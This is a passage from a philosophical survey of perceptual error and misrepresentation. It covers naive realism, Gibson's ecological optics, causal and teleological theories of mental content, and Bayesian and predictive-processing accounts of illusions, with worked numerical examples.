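5. The disc is not elliptical, so its looking elliptical must be a matter of judgement.
6. But the viewer sees a coloured thing with clear edges, so the experience already includes a shape, and that shape is elliptical.

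If this is right, disjunctivism does not help. It lets naive realists treat hallucination as a wholly different state because the person perceives nothing, but the viewer of the disc is plainly perceiving something. Naive realists also cannot treat illusions as rare exceptions, because people systematically misjudge distance as things get farther away. Direct contact would then be limited to the occasional object at a distance people judge correctly.

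Millar notes that other theories can attribute error to judgement without this difficulty. If the senses supply only raw sensations, judgement adds the shape whether the person is right or wrong. By contrast, naive realists attribute seeing a shape correctly to the senses but mistakes about the same property to judgement.

Genone (2016), in *Comments on ‘Naïve Realism and Illusion’ by Boyd Millar*, restates the challenge without assuming that experience itself can be mistaken. He says the fair question is why an experience made up of real things and their properties sometimes leads to false beliefs. This correction is reasonable, but it does not affect step 6, which concerns how the disc looks, not whether the experience is in error.

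French and Phillips (2020) give a better answer in *Austerity and Illusion*. They reject the assumption that two experiences can differ in character only if they present different things or properties. People can also be aware of the same things in different ways. When someone takes off their glasses, their view of a churchyard blurs, but the churchyard need not seem to have changed. They apply this to a red car that looks orange under a street lamp. The viewer is aware of the car and its redness both at night and by day, but the lighting changes how they are aware of them.

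The viewer would then be aware of the disc's real, circular shape, and the lens would affect how the viewer is aware of it. The experience still involves a shape, and naive realists do not have to find anything elliptical for the viewer to see. This blocks Millar's argument at step 5.

Appealing to ways of seeing also gives up some of what made naive realism attractive. The wall's whiteness was supposed to explain why it looks white. If the visitor is aware of that same whiteness and the wall looks yellow, whiteness explains the look only in combination with a way of seeing it. We then face a new form of Broad's question, which is why this way of being aware of white makes it look yellow rather than blue. Citing the lamp only identifies a cause, which every theory accepts. Similarly, a viewer of the Müller-Lyer lines would be aware of two equal lengths in ways that make them look unequal.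 This is consistent, but it leaves their looking unequal unexplained.

Byrne and Green argue that once naive realists allow for ways of being aware, the core of their view is the denial that experience represents. Knowledge cannot be false, but it has a fallible counterpart in belief. Awareness, as naive realists understand it, has no such counterpart, so illusions never involve an error in perception itself. A naive realist can accept that and call something an illusion when it tends to mislead.

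### Gibson and the light

French and Phillips leave it to psychologists to explain how the brain makes experience possible. They allow that visual processing may involve a kind of inference about what is outside, as long as it does not produce a representational experience. The American psychologist James Gibson held that perception is direct in a further sense. In *The Senses Considered as Perceptual Systems* (1966) and *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), he argued that perceivers do not need to infer, because the light around them already contains enough information.

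Psychologists had usually started from the image in a motionless eye, which is ambiguous. As the drawing shows, a short line nearby can take up the same angle at the eye as a longer one farther off. Gibson started from a moving animal surrounded by structured light. Some patterns in that light stay the same as the animal moves, and he thought these "invariants" specify what is there.

Suppose that someone whose eyes are at height *E* looks across flat ground at a post of height *H*, at distance *D*. In a picture of the scene, the post's full height is proportional to *H*/*D*, and the part below the horizon is proportional to *E*/*D*. Dividing one by the other gives

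(*H*/*D*) ÷ (*E*/*D*) = *H*/*E*.

If the horizon cuts a post halfway up, the post is twice as high as the viewer's eyes, however far away it is. An animal whose visual system responds to the ratio of the post's full height to the part below the horizon does not have to estimate the distance and then calculate the height.

Gibson explained many errors by a lack of information. Fog reduces the information available, and so do laboratory experiments in which people look through a peephole with one eye. He said that the Müller-Lyer fins alter the information about the line, so nobody should expect the line to look as it would without them. He also allowed for misinformation. A person who walks into a closed glass door has picked up the information that light from an open doorway normally provides.

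Lack of information explains why the person fails to see the glass, but not why they take the doorway to be open, the same gap we found in the Prābhākara theory. Misinformation would explain that mistake, but it is an awkward idea for Gibson. Suppose a hidden platform raises the floor in front of someone by 20 centimetres. Their eyes are 1.6 metres above their own feet but only 1.4 metres above the floor they are looking at, so a 1.4-metre post reaches eye level, as a 1.6-metre post normally would. In 1987 William Warren and Suzanne Whang used a hidden raised floor like this, and people judged that they could walk through narrower openings than usual. They seem to have picked up the ratio of width to eye height correctly and still got the size wrong. Either the ratio was not information about size in that room, or information does not guarantee the fact it is about, in which case picking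 it up is not enough for perceiving how things are.

### The exchange of 1981

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised related objections in *How Direct Is Visual Perception?* (1981). Their first was that Gibson put no limit on what people can pick up. Someone could say that experts recognise a Leonardo by picking up the property of being a Leonardo, which doesn't explain how they recognise it.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also argued that the eye detects light rather than the scene itself. If the right light reaches someone when the scene is absent, they will seem to see the scene, but they won't if the scene is present without the light. Gibson's answer was that the light carries information about the scene. But if this means only that the two are correlated, the scene equally carries information about the light. Something has to make the perceiver treat the light as a sign of the scene, and the only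 candidate Fodor and Pylyshyn could see was inference.

Finally, Fodor and Pylyshyn distinguished seeing a thing from seeing it *as* something. A lost sailor may look straight at the Pole Star, but it will help only if the sailor sees it as the Pole Star. A sailor who takes it for another star may steer the wrong way. Both sailors pick up the star's light, so Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that mental representation was needed to distinguish the two cases.

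Michael Turvey, Robert Shaw, Edward Reed and William Mace replied in the same journal that year. They limited pickup to properties that natural laws connect with patterns in light, sound or other energy. No law connects being a painting by Leonardo with a pattern in the light, so the limit excludes that property and answers the charge of triviality. The laws need to hold only in the surroundings where an animal lives. They argued that, in those surroundings, an animal perceives what a pattern specifies by responding to the pattern, without needing to infer it.

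Turvey and his colleagues used the shark as one of their examples. Adrianus Kalmijn had shown that sharks can find a flatfish under sand by the weak electric field around its body. In the shark's normal surroundings, a field of that kind specifies something to eat. The shark need not know this as a premise, and it would be odd to insist that it reasons its way to the fish. Turvey and his colleagues therefore had a good reply on the question of inference.

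Their laws explain error less well. When Kalmijn buried electrodes that produced a similar field, the sharks dug for them too. Turvey and his colleagues can say that the law does not cover seabeds with electrodes, which explains why the shark's usual success is no guide to what happens there. But the shark also seems to have mistaken the electrodes for food, as the sailor mistook one star for another. To call this a mistake, we need a reason to think that the shark's response to the field is about food, and not just about fields of that kind, which the electrodes did produce.

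## Misrepresentation in causal and functional theories of content

Many philosophers since the 1970s have tried to explain why a state, such as the shark's response to the electric field, is about one thing and not another. They have usually started from causes. They want an explanation that doesn't presuppose meaning, so they can't say that the response is about food because the shark takes it that way.

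The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces current interest in these theories to a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe and illustrates them with identical twins. A photograph of Judy may look just as much like her twin, Trudy, but it is of Judy because Judy played the right part in producing it. Similarly, perhaps some thoughts are about cows because cows cause them.

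### A horse at dusk

Suppose that seeing a cow puts a person's brain into a certain state, S. One evening the person sees a horse across a dim field, goes into S, and takes the horse for a cow. The simplest causal theory, on which a state means whatever causes it, cannot describe the case this way:

1. S means whatever causes it.
2. Cows cause S, and so do horses at dusk.
3. So S means *cow or horse at dusk*.
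4. The animal in the field is a horse at dusk.
5. So the person has made no mistake.

By the same reasoning, every other mistake counts as a success. If a drug can cause S, then on this theory the drug is one of the things S means. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and Jerry Fodor gave it its best-known form in 1984. Montague had already seen that different causes can produce the same brain state, and like him, causal theorists need a way to choose among those causes.

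An obvious repair is to say that S means only what causes it under normal conditions, such as good light and a sober observer. But Fodor asked why S should then mean *cow* and not *cow in good light*. Even if S means *cow* when the light is good, the theory doesn't explain why it keeps that meaning at dusk, when other things cause it.

### Does correlation already allow for error?

Sober, Shapiro and Roche, in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, think these theories can easily allow for error. If a belief means whatever it is positively correlated with, it can be false, because two things can be correlated without always occurring together. Some invented figures for 1,000 glances across the field show how this works.

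| What is in the field | Glances | Glances that produce S |
|---|---|---|
| A cow | 100 | 90 |
| A horse at dusk | 100 | 10 |
| Neither | 800 | 0 |

S is positively correlated with cows, yet ten times it occurs without one. If S means *cow*, those are ten errors.

Fodor had argued that S must be better correlated with *cow or horse at dusk* than with *cow*. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, point out that he was using "correlation" for the probability of the thing given the state. On that measure the disjunction does win, by 1 to 0.9. The usual statistical measure is

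r = [Pr(X and S) − Pr(X)Pr(S)] ÷ √[Pr(X)Pr(not X)Pr(S)Pr(not S)].

For cows this gives 0.08 ÷ 0.09, or about 0.89. For cows or horses at dusk it gives 0.08 ÷ 0.12, or about 0.67.

Sober and his colleagues are right that correlation leaves room for error. But S is positively correlated with the disjunction too, so positive correlation alone does not settle which of the two it means. Choosing the *highest* correlation gives the right answer here only if we ignore what happens between the cow and the brain. Suppose that S occurs on exactly those 100 glances when a certain kind of pattern falls on the retina. S then has a correlation of 1 with the pattern, so by this rule it means the pattern, and even at dusk the person was right that the pattern was there.

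The distality problem is to explain why people who see a cow across a field represent the cow and not the pattern on their retinas. Roche and Sober examined seven basic theories that use only causes and probabilities, along with 240 combinations of them, and proved that none can solve both this problem and the disjunction problem. A theory that assigns content by how probable a thing makes the mental state S favours the retinal pattern, because the pattern is closer to S in the causal chain. A theory that uses how probable S makes the thing can favour the cow over any one retinal pattern, but not over *cow or horse at dusk*, which is never less probable than *cow*.

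This result gives causal theorists a reason to look for something to add to their theories. Sober and his colleagues appeal to natural selection and describe circumstances in which it would lead organisms to form a belief with the narrower content.

### Learning and dependence

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that a cow is present only if, given the state, the probability that a cow is present is 1. Information in this sense can't be false, so Dretske explained error by separating the period in which someone learns a concept from their later use of it. A teacher shows a child cows in good conditions and corrects the child until only cows produce a particular internal state. That state then means *cow*. After the lessons are over, a horse at dusk can produce the same state, and the child misrepresents the horse as a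 cow.

In *Covariance II* and the chapters that follow it in *Meaning and Mental Representation* (1989), Cummins asks what would have happened if a horse had crossed the field at dusk during the lessons. If the horse would have produced S, then S was never a perfect sign of cows, and the teacher was lucky that no horse appeared. Cummins adds that people seem to learn to identify things without ever becoming perfect at it, and that the account does not cover innate representations.

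Fodor's own solution, published in 1987 and refined in 1990, is that S means the thing whose link to S does not depend on other things' links to S. This does not rely on anyone's learning history. Suppose cows cause S, and horses at dusk cause S only because they look like cows. If cows did not cause S, horses would not either. But if the person learned to tell the two apart, cows would still cause S after horses had stopped. The horse's link to S therefore depends on the cow's link, and not the other way round, a relation Fodor called asymmetric dependence. An error occurs when something causes S through a dependent link.

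Cummins objects that Fodor's theory works only if we choose carefully which changes to imagine. If the look of a cow no longer caused S, then neither cows nor horses at dusk would cause it, as Fodor wants. But if a disease changed how cows look, cows would stop causing S while horses at dusk would still cause it. To get the right answer, Fodor has to imagine breaking the link between cows and S by changing the perceiver's brain, but breaking the link between horses and S by changing how the horses look. Cummins allows that Fodor could write these rules into the theory, but doubts that the theory would then still explain why S means *cow*.

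He also describes a girl called Broomhilda, whose tribe needs a mouse for a potion. Mice are so rare that she has never seen one, and she learns to catch them by practising on shrews. The mental state she acquires is about mice, so when a shrew sets it off, it misrepresents the shrew. But it would not respond to mice if it did not respond to shrews, so the dependence runs in both directions. Fodor replies that only her present dispositions count, however she acquired them. That seems to leave out the tribe's purpose in training its children, which is to get a mouse and is what makes the state about mice.

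### The bacterium and the magnet

By 1986 Dretske was appealing to purposes of this kind. He proposed that a state means what it has the function of indicating, which allows for error because things can fail to perform their functions. A fuel gauge, for example, has the function of indicating how much fuel is in the tank, so if someone fills the tank with water and the gauge reads "full", it is wrong.

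Theories of this kind usually explain the functions of the eye and the brain by natural selection, since nobody designed them. Roughly, a trait's function is whatever earlier examples of it did that led natural selection to favour it. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, and a heart too damaged to pump still has that function.

Dretske tested his proposal on a marine bacterium that contains tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere the earth's magnetic field slopes downwards towards the north, so the magnets steer the bacterium down, away from the surface water, whose oxygen would kill it. A bar magnet held nearby can lead the bacterium up into that water, where it dies. This seems to be an example of what Dretske was looking for, "nature's way of making a mistake".

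But it is a mistake only if the magnets have the function of indicating where the oxygen-free water is. One could say instead that their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, and that they do this perfectly even as the bacterium swims to its death. They would then be wrong only if something jammed them or reversed their polarity. Natural selection favoured the magnets because they did both, indicating where the oxygen-free water was by indicating the direction of the field.

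Dretske's answer was that the bacterium is too simple to settle the matter. If it also had a temperature sensor, and either device could make it turn, the state that controls the turning would not indicate the magnetic field, because warm water could produce that state too. But the state might still indicate another disjunction, *a change in the field or in the temperature*. Dretske therefore required a creature that can keep learning new signs of the same thing, so that no fixed list of signs could be the content. This requirement seems to rule out error in any perceptual system that is innate and cannot learn, and in 1988 he apparently dropped it as a general requirement. Cummins adds that it does not help with mice and shrews, because it excludes only the signs by which a creature detects things in the world, and mice and shrews are both things in the world.

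### The frog and the pellet

Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, which in a pond are often flies. They will also snap at pellets. Whether a frog is wrong about a pellet depends on what its visual state means, and philosophers disagree about that.

Fodor thought that appealing to natural selection could not settle whether a frog's state represents flies or small, dark, moving things. If all the small, dark, moving things around the frog are flies, snapping at either is equally useful. He concluded that "huffing and puffing and piling on the teleology" does not solve the disjunction problem. Shapiro (1992), in *Darwin and Disjunction*, replies that biologists who study foraging can't treat the two descriptions as equivalent, because a state solves a problem for an animal only under some descriptions. The frog's problem is finding food, and darkness and movement matter only as signs of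 it.

Ruth Millikan has a similar theory, in which a state means whatever had to be true for the systems that use it to do their job in the way that led natural selection to favour those systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains this with beavers, which slap the water with their tails to warn of danger. Beavers that hear a slap dive for cover. Diving helped earlier beavers survive when there was danger, so a slap means that there is danger at that place and time, and a slap in a safe pond is false.

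The system that uses the frog's visual state controls the tongue, and its job is to get food. Snapping did this when there was food in front of the frog, so the state means *frog food* rather than a pattern on the retina, which would not feed the frog. By the same reasoning, the bacterium's magnets indicate oxygen-free water, and the bar magnet does cause an error.

Karen Neander looked instead at what produces the state. In her view, a perceptual state means whatever the system evolved to respond to by producing it. A frog's eyes respond to size, darkness and movement. They do not respond to nutritional value, so natural selection can't have favoured them for doing so. They also respond to light, but Neander held that evolution favoured this response only as a means of responding to the moving object, so the state is about the object.

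The table shows what follows for pellets, with a third view on which the state is about flies as a natural kind.

| What the frog's state means | Defended by | An inedible pellet | A nutritious pellet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog food | Millikan | Wrong | Right |
| Something small, dark and moving | Neander | Right | Right |
| A fly | Manolo Martínez | Wrong | Wrong |

On Neander's theory, frogs can still misperceive. A frog with a certain kind of brain damage will try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own legs. But the theory also implies that a healthy frog with a stomach full of lead shot has made no perceptual error, which is a little odd. Neander can reply that the frog saw correctly and only its snapping failed, and that vision scientists describe the frog's abilities this way.

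Millikan's theory has stranger consequences. Paul Pietroski imagined colour-blind creatures called kimu, some of which acquire a mutation that lets them detect red. They like seeing red, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise. Natural selection favours the mutation only because this habit happens to keep them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's state means something like *fewer snorf this way*, even though a kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf to look at a red flag. Millikan accepts this consequence, though most people would say that the kimu see red.

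Neander's theory also handles the case of the visitor in the lamplit room better. If human vision evolved to produce a certain state in response to yellow surfaces, then that state is wrong when a white wall under a yellow lamp produces it. The state does not mean *yellow wall or white wall under a yellow lamp*, because we have no reason to think that natural selection favoured responding to white walls in that way. This fills a gap in intentionalism, provided that yellow is a property of surfaces that eyes can respond to.

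Both theories face a well-known objection because they make content depend on history. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined a chance collision of particles producing an exact physical copy of him, which he called Swampman. A Swampman version of the visitor would look at the wall and say "It's yellow", but none of its states would have evolved to do anything. On these theories it would have no beliefs or perceptions, and so would not be wrong. Cummins thinks this makes Millikan's theory unsuitable for computational psychology, which treats two systems as the same if they run the same program on the same data. Millikan and Neander reply that intuitions about Swampman are unreliable, just as people once found it natural to think there could be water without H₂O.

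### Wrong every time

The visitor's mistake is unusual, because most walls that look yellow are yellow. But eliminativists about colour think people are wrong about the colour of every wall and tomato, and always in the same way. In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, Mendelovici (2012) argues that causal and functional theories cannot allow for such consistent error.

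She compares such a state to an exam that reliably gives a student the same score but does not measure what it is supposed to. The scores must still depend on something, perhaps the student's hours of preparation. Likewise, a state that reliably misrepresents tracks something, but not what it represents.

Suppose that tomatoes look red but nothing is red, and that the experience tracks a type of reflectance. People could still use the experience to find their cars in a car park, and their ancestors could have used it to tell one kind of thing from another. Natural selection would then have favoured the experience because it tracked reflectance. On a theory like Millikan's or Neander's, it follows that the experience represents reflectance, so it is correct. The theory could count the experience as mistaken if the world had once contained colours and then lost them, but even then the content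 would shift to reflectance as selection continued.

Fodor's theory has a similar difficulty. He would have to say that the link between reflectance and the experience depends on a stronger link between redness and the experience, although nothing has ever been red.

Mendelovici objects that these theories make it too easy to conclude that colours are real, though she does not claim that they are unreal. Someone could argue that people have useful experiences of red, and that some things are therefore red, without examining any objects. She also thinks reliable error could explain some patterns in what people get right and wrong. People can recognise a dictionary in the dark by its weight, but may wrongly infer that it would be hard to lift on the moon. Perhaps they represent heaviness as a property of the book itself but track a relation between the book and the earth.

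Artiga (2013), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, replies that functional theories can accommodate most cases of reliable error. Cockroaches run when hairs on their abdomens detect fast-moving air. The state that makes them run means that a predator is near. It is probably false most of the time, but natural selection could favour it because missing a single predator can be fatal. In another case, a circle surrounded by large circles always looks smaller than an equal circle surrounded by small ones. This error is a by-product of a system that usually gets sizes right.

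In reply, *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation* (Mendelovici, 2016) tightened her definition so that a state reliably misrepresents a property only if *all* attributions of the property that use that state are false. This excludes the cockroach because it is sometimes right.

Artiga grants that functional theories exclude one kind of case, in which natural selection favours a state for tracking one property although the state represents another. But on these theories a state represents whatever explains its selection, so he thinks that objecting to this exclusion only restates the theory. He also denies that anyone could establish so easily that colours are real. People can't tell by introspection which property their experience of red represents, so scientists would have to find out. If they found that colour experiences had never tracked anything,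 Artiga would conclude that these experiences don't represent anything and so are not false.

Artiga is right that a theory is not at fault just for having consequences. But eliminativists do not deny that colour experience tracks reflectance. They say tomatoes look a way they are not, and a functional theorist has to reject this, either by taking reflectance to be what the experience represents or by denying that it represents anything. Rejecting it may be correct, and Mendelovici's dictionary example suggests how one might find out, since the inferences people draw are evidence of what they represent. A functional theorist could answer that the mistake about the moon lies in a belief about weight, and that the feeling of heaviness is accurate.

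### Errors that a system can detect

On a functional theory, whether a frog is wrong depends on what is in front of it and how its ancestors survived, and the frog knows neither. Mark Bickhard thinks an adequate theory must also explain how a system could detect its own errors. A frog cannot do this by comparing its visual state with the pellet, because it would need another way of representing the pellet, and would then have to check whether that representation was correct.

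In *The interactivist model*, Bickhard (2009) presents representation as arising from a particular kind of function, in which a state indicates that some interaction with the surroundings is possible. The frog's state might indicate that it can flick out its tongue, swallow, and be fed. If the frog tries this and the interaction goes differently, the indication was false, and the frog has some sign of that without inspecting the pellet from outside.

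This gives a natural explanation of how animals learn from mistakes, but the frog cannot tell from the sign what went wrong. A frog that fails to catch anything may have snapped at a shadow or narrowly missed a real fly. Learning is also impossible if the organism does not survive the failed interaction, as when the bar magnet leads the bacterium into water that kills it.

The visitor can discover the error by switching off the lamp and opening the curtains, but they are wrong before doing this and would be wrong even if they never checked. Bickhard can accept this, since he requires only that the system be *able* to detect its errors. He then needs to explain what makes the visitor's state an error before anyone checks. His answer is that the state already indicates something false about how such a check would turn out.

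## Perception as inference and the errors it predicts

Bickhard's idea that a perceptual state involves expectations about what would happen next is related to an older theory. In the 1860s the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz argued that people perceive by unconscious inference. Many different scenes could send the same light to the eye, so what someone sees is a best guess about which scene is there, given the light and past experience. Even a reasonable guess can be false, so the theory inherently allows for error.

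Modern versions formalize the guess with Bayes's rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis given new evidence. The rule combines how probable the hypothesis was beforehand (the prior) with how well it predicts the evidence (the likelihood). Many vision scientists now think that quite a few illusions are what a good estimator should produce.

### A worked estimate

Suppose a visual system has to estimate how fast something is moving to the right, with negative numbers for motion to the left. Before any evidence comes in, the likeliest speed is 0, and the possible speeds form a bell curve (a Gaussian) around it with a standard deviation of 4. The eye then measures a speed of 10. The measurement is noisy, and its errors also form a bell curve. The best estimate is a weighted average:

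estimate = (*P*² × measurement + *M*² × prior mean) ÷ (*P*² + *M*²).

Here *P* is the standard deviation of the prior and *M* is the standard deviation of the measurement. If the evidence is sharp, with *M* = 1, the estimate is (16 × 10 + 1 × 0) ÷ 17, or about 9.4. Blurring the evidence pulls the estimate towards 0.

| Standard deviation of the measurement | Estimated speed | Standard deviation of the estimate |
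|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 3.9 |
| No usable evidence | 0 | 4 |

As the evidence weakens to nothing, the estimate moves back to the prior and its uncertainty grows to what it was before the measurement. An estimator that works properly would therefore not be confident without evidence, unlike an AI model that confidently describes an image it never received.

If speeds in the world really do follow the prior, a perceiver with blurred evidence does better on average by halving every measurement, reporting 5 after measuring 10, for example. The average squared error is then 8, compared with 16 for always reporting the measurement itself. But halving does worse for fast things. When something really moves at 10, the average squared error is 29 with halving and 16 without. The rule that does best overall therefore systematically makes fast things look too slow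 in poor conditions.

### Slow motion

*Motion illusions as optimal percepts* (Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson, 2002) uses this reasoning to explain some odd mistakes in how people see moving shapes. A detector that covers only a small patch of a straight edge can register motion perpendicular to the edge but not along it, so the visual system has to combine measurements from several edges to determine how a whole shape is moving.

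When a thin, slanted rhombus moves horizontally, people see it move horizontally if it stands out clearly from the background, but diagonally if it is faint. A fat rhombus seems to move horizontally in both cases. Earlier researchers proposed that vision finds the one motion that fits every edge, or that it averages the edges' separate motions, but neither rule explains all of these cases.

Weiss and colleagues' model assumes only that measurements are noisy and that slow motions are more common than fast ones. To take some invented numbers, suppose a thin rhombus moves right at a speed of 10, and its two pairs of edges face 40 and 50 degrees away from the horizontal. The edges then move at about 7.7 and 6.4, measured at right angles to each edge. If the rhombus were instead moving diagonally, at 45 degrees and a speed of 7.1, both speeds would be about 7. Clear measurements can rule out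 the diagonal motion, but noisy ones cannot, and the prior makes it more probable because it is slower. The edges of a fat rhombus face in very different directions, so no slower motion comes close to fitting both edges' measurements.

Weiss and colleagues showed three people faint moving rhombuses that ranged from thin to fat, 100 presentations each, and asked them to mark the direction of motion with a cursor. As the rhombus got fatter, the reported direction shifted gradually from diagonal towards horizontal, as the model predicted. The model has one adjustable number, the ratio of the noise to the spread of the prior. Weiss and colleagues set this number by hand, but making it ten times larger or smaller did not change the pattern.

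The same model reproduced the main patterns in several earlier experiments. In one, a faint striped pattern seemed to move more slowly than a bold one. In another, people did far worse than chance when judging whether faint slanted lines were moving up or down. The model did not capture exactly how apparent speed depends on contrast. Weiss and colleagues got a better fit only after adding a step for how people perceive contrast.

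They also admitted that they had no direct evidence for the slow-motion prior. This matters because someone who can choose any prior can explain almost any illusion. Their explanation is more convincing because one simple prior accounts for many effects, but a better test, which they proposed, would be to measure how fast things typically move across people's eyes.

### The smaller box feels heavier

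When someone lifts two boxes of equal weight but different sizes, the smaller one feels heavier. The French physician Augustin Charpentier described this size-weight illusion in 1891. Larger things usually weigh more, so a perceiver who combined this expectation with the feeling in the hands should judge the larger box heavier. The illusion goes the other way, so some psychologists have called it "anti-Bayesian".

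According to *Size, weight, and expectations*, a common explanation is that people judge weight relative to the weight they expected. The small box is heavier than it looks, so it feels heavy. Experience seems to play a part. *Mass Is All That Matters in the Size–Weight Illusion* describes an experiment in which people spent several days lifting sets of objects in which the smaller ones were heavier, and the illusion shrank and eventually reversed. But the surprise cannot simply come from lifting with the wrong force, because people quickly adjust their force to the real weights while the illusion stays the same, as Wolf, Bergmann Tiest and Drewing (2018) point out in *A mass-density model can account for the size-weight illusion*. They propose instead that people average an object's felt weight with a second estimate based on its density.

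Peters, Ma and Shams (2016) try to show that the illusion is Bayesian in *The Size-Weight Illusion is not anti-Bayesian after all*. They suggest that people compare hypotheses about which object is denser and use the result to estimate weight.

Bays (2024), in *Weight illusions explained by efficient coding based on correlated natural statistics*, assumes that the nervous system represents common things more precisely than rare ones. A large, light box is unusual, and an even lighter box of that size is rarer still, so the system encodes the lower weights less precisely. The feeling in the hands is then compatible with a range of weights that stretches further down than up. The average of that range is too low, so the large box feels light. For a small, heavy box, the range stretches further up, so the box feels heavy. A Bayesian estimate can therefore move away from what the person expected.

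*The size-weight illusion and beyond* (Pisu, Graf and Adams, 2025) tested these proposals on a wider range of objects. Thirty people lifted pairs of cubes from a set of 15 that varied in size, weight and density, and estimated the weight of each cube. The illusion appeared even when the cubes differed only slightly in density, so it can occur without a large surprise. Density's effect on judgements was also about three times as large when the two cubes weighed the same as when their weights were very different.

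The model of Peters and colleagues explained only about 41 per cent of the variation in the bias. Bays's model and the averaging model did better, but neither captured how one cube affects the apparent weight of the other. Pisu and colleagues built their own model, similar to Bays's, which fitted the average judgements very well but got their variability wrong. People's judgements varied mainly with the difference in weight between the cubes, whereas the model predicted they would vary mainly with the difference in size. None of the Bayesian models they tested fitted all the data, and the cause of the illusion remains unknown.

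This counts against the general claim that illusions are optimal estimates, at least until someone finds a Bayesian model of weight perception that passes this sort of test. It does not undermine the explanation of the rhombus, which depends on a different prior and different evidence.

### Good guesses that are false

An illusion can be the best estimate and still be an error. Suppose that, of every 100 rooms a visitor enters, five have yellow walls in ordinary light, one has white walls under a yellow lamp, and the rest send no yellow light to the eye. When yellow light reaches the visitor's eye, the probability that the wall is yellow is 5 ÷ 6, or about 83 per cent. Yellow is therefore the best guess, but it is false in the room with the yellow lamp.

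A good method of choosing a content can still choose one that doesn't match the target, just as a careful doctor can make the most reasonable diagnosis and be mistaken about the patient. When Weiss and colleagues say that motion illusions are not the result of "sloppy computation", they are defending the inference without claiming that its conclusion is true.

The guess is also best only given the information used to make it. The person who screwed in the bulb knows about the lamp and should conclude that the wall is white, but the wall still looks yellow. Bayesians therefore have to say that the visual system makes its estimate without using everything the person knows. Fodor would agree, but it means that "optimal" describes only part of a mind.

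### Two meanings of "error"

Predictive processing extends the inference theory to the whole brain. Its supporters think the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input, using a model of what causes that input. Higher levels send predictions down, and lower levels send back the prediction error, which is the difference between the prediction and what arrived. The brain can reduce this error by revising its model or by acting so that the prediction comes true.

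Prediction error is a mismatch between predicted and actual sensory input, so it can be low when someone is wrong about the world. Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, give the example of someone who wakes at night and sees a sinister figure in the corner. The figure would explain the dim input very well. The person gets input that the figure doesn't explain only after turning on the light, and then sees a pile of clothes on a chair.

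The philosopher Jakob Hohwy, in *The Predictive Mind* (2013), used this difference in time to define misperception. In his example, someone takes a dog in a field at night for a sheep. Perceiving a sheep reduces prediction error for now but undermines its reduction in the long run, perhaps by leaving the person with false expectations about where sheep are. The definition is meant to explain why the state is a false representation of a sheep and not a true one of *a sheep or a dog at night*.

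Kiefer (2014), in *Chapter 8*, a commentary on that part of the book, objects that some misperceptions never cause a prediction to fail. For example, the person might leave the field and never think of the animal again, or might die on the spot. Kiefer suggests that a misperception need only raise the *risk* of later prediction error. Hohwy liked this suggestion but thought it needed much more work.

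Even so, a wrong perception does not always carry a greater risk of later surprises than a correct one. Suppose someone visits a city on the one day in ten years when it snows. Seeing the snow correctly may give them worse expectations about the city's weather than mistaking it for blossom would. Hohwy can appeal to everything else the person would expect about blossom, but then it is hard to say which predictions count without already knowing which perception was true.

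Hohwy also suggested that all perceptual inference is misperception to some degree, because some prediction error always remains. Kiefer replies that a state can leave something unsettled without getting it wrong. For example, someone who sees an animal in the dark but can't yet tell what kind it is has an incomplete perception, not a false one.

Kiefer and Hohwy later proposed a more exact measure in *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models* (2018). Exact Bayesian inference is often too hard to carry out, so they suppose that the brain settles for an approximation. If *q* is the probability that the approximation gives to each hypothesis, and *p* is the probability that exact inference from the brain's own model would give it, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is

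*D* = Σ *q* log(*q*/*p*).

Suppose *p* is 0.5 for a sheep and 0.5 for a dog, but the brain's quick approximation, *q*, is 0.9 for a sheep and 0.1 for a dog. Then *D* is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. If *q* and *p* are the same, *D* is 0.

But *D* is also 0 if both give 0.9 to a sheep and the animal is a dog. It measures only how far the brain departs from its own model, so it can't detect that the model is wrong about the field. Kiefer and Hohwy recognise this and add a measure of objective misrepresentation based on correspondence with the facts. That measure requires the brain's states to be about something already.

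### Where the content comes from

Critics argue that the inference theory relies on a notion of content that it does not itself supply. In the worked estimate, the number 5 was wrong because it stood for a speed. The same arithmetic could be used to estimate a temperature, so the formula does not determine which quantity the number represents. Wiese (2016), in *What are the contents of representations in predictive processing?*, accordingly distinguishes a state's mathematical content, such as a probability distribution, from its cognitive content, which is about things like speeds and sheep.

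Kirchhoff and Robertson (2018), in *Enactivism and predictive processing*, raise this objection to the Kullback–Leibler measure. They argue that it measures how things vary together, and that such facts do not settle what a state represents. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020), which is sympathetic to predictive accounts, agrees with them and calls misrepresentation "an outstanding issue". *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) similarly objects that a prior about hidden causes is already an expectation *about* something, so it cannot explain how a brain comes to have states about anything.

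Kirchhoff and Robertson respond by rejecting representation. On their view, the brain adjusts to its surroundings without describing them. This avoids the borrowing, but it also loses the explanation of error that made the theory attractive, because a visual system that represents nothing can't be wrong about the colour of a lamplit wall, even if it responds badly to the wall.

Kiefer and Hohwy instead compare the brain's model to a map. The model represents the world because the relations among its parts resemble those among causes in the world, and each part gets its content from its place in the whole. This explains how a model can be partly wrong. But someone who mistakes a dog for a sheep may have an excellent model of both animals, just as someone with a perfect map can be wrong about where they are on it. The "sheep" part of the model still fits sheep, so, as with Cummins's chess program,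 something other than resemblance has to make it a mistake about this animal.

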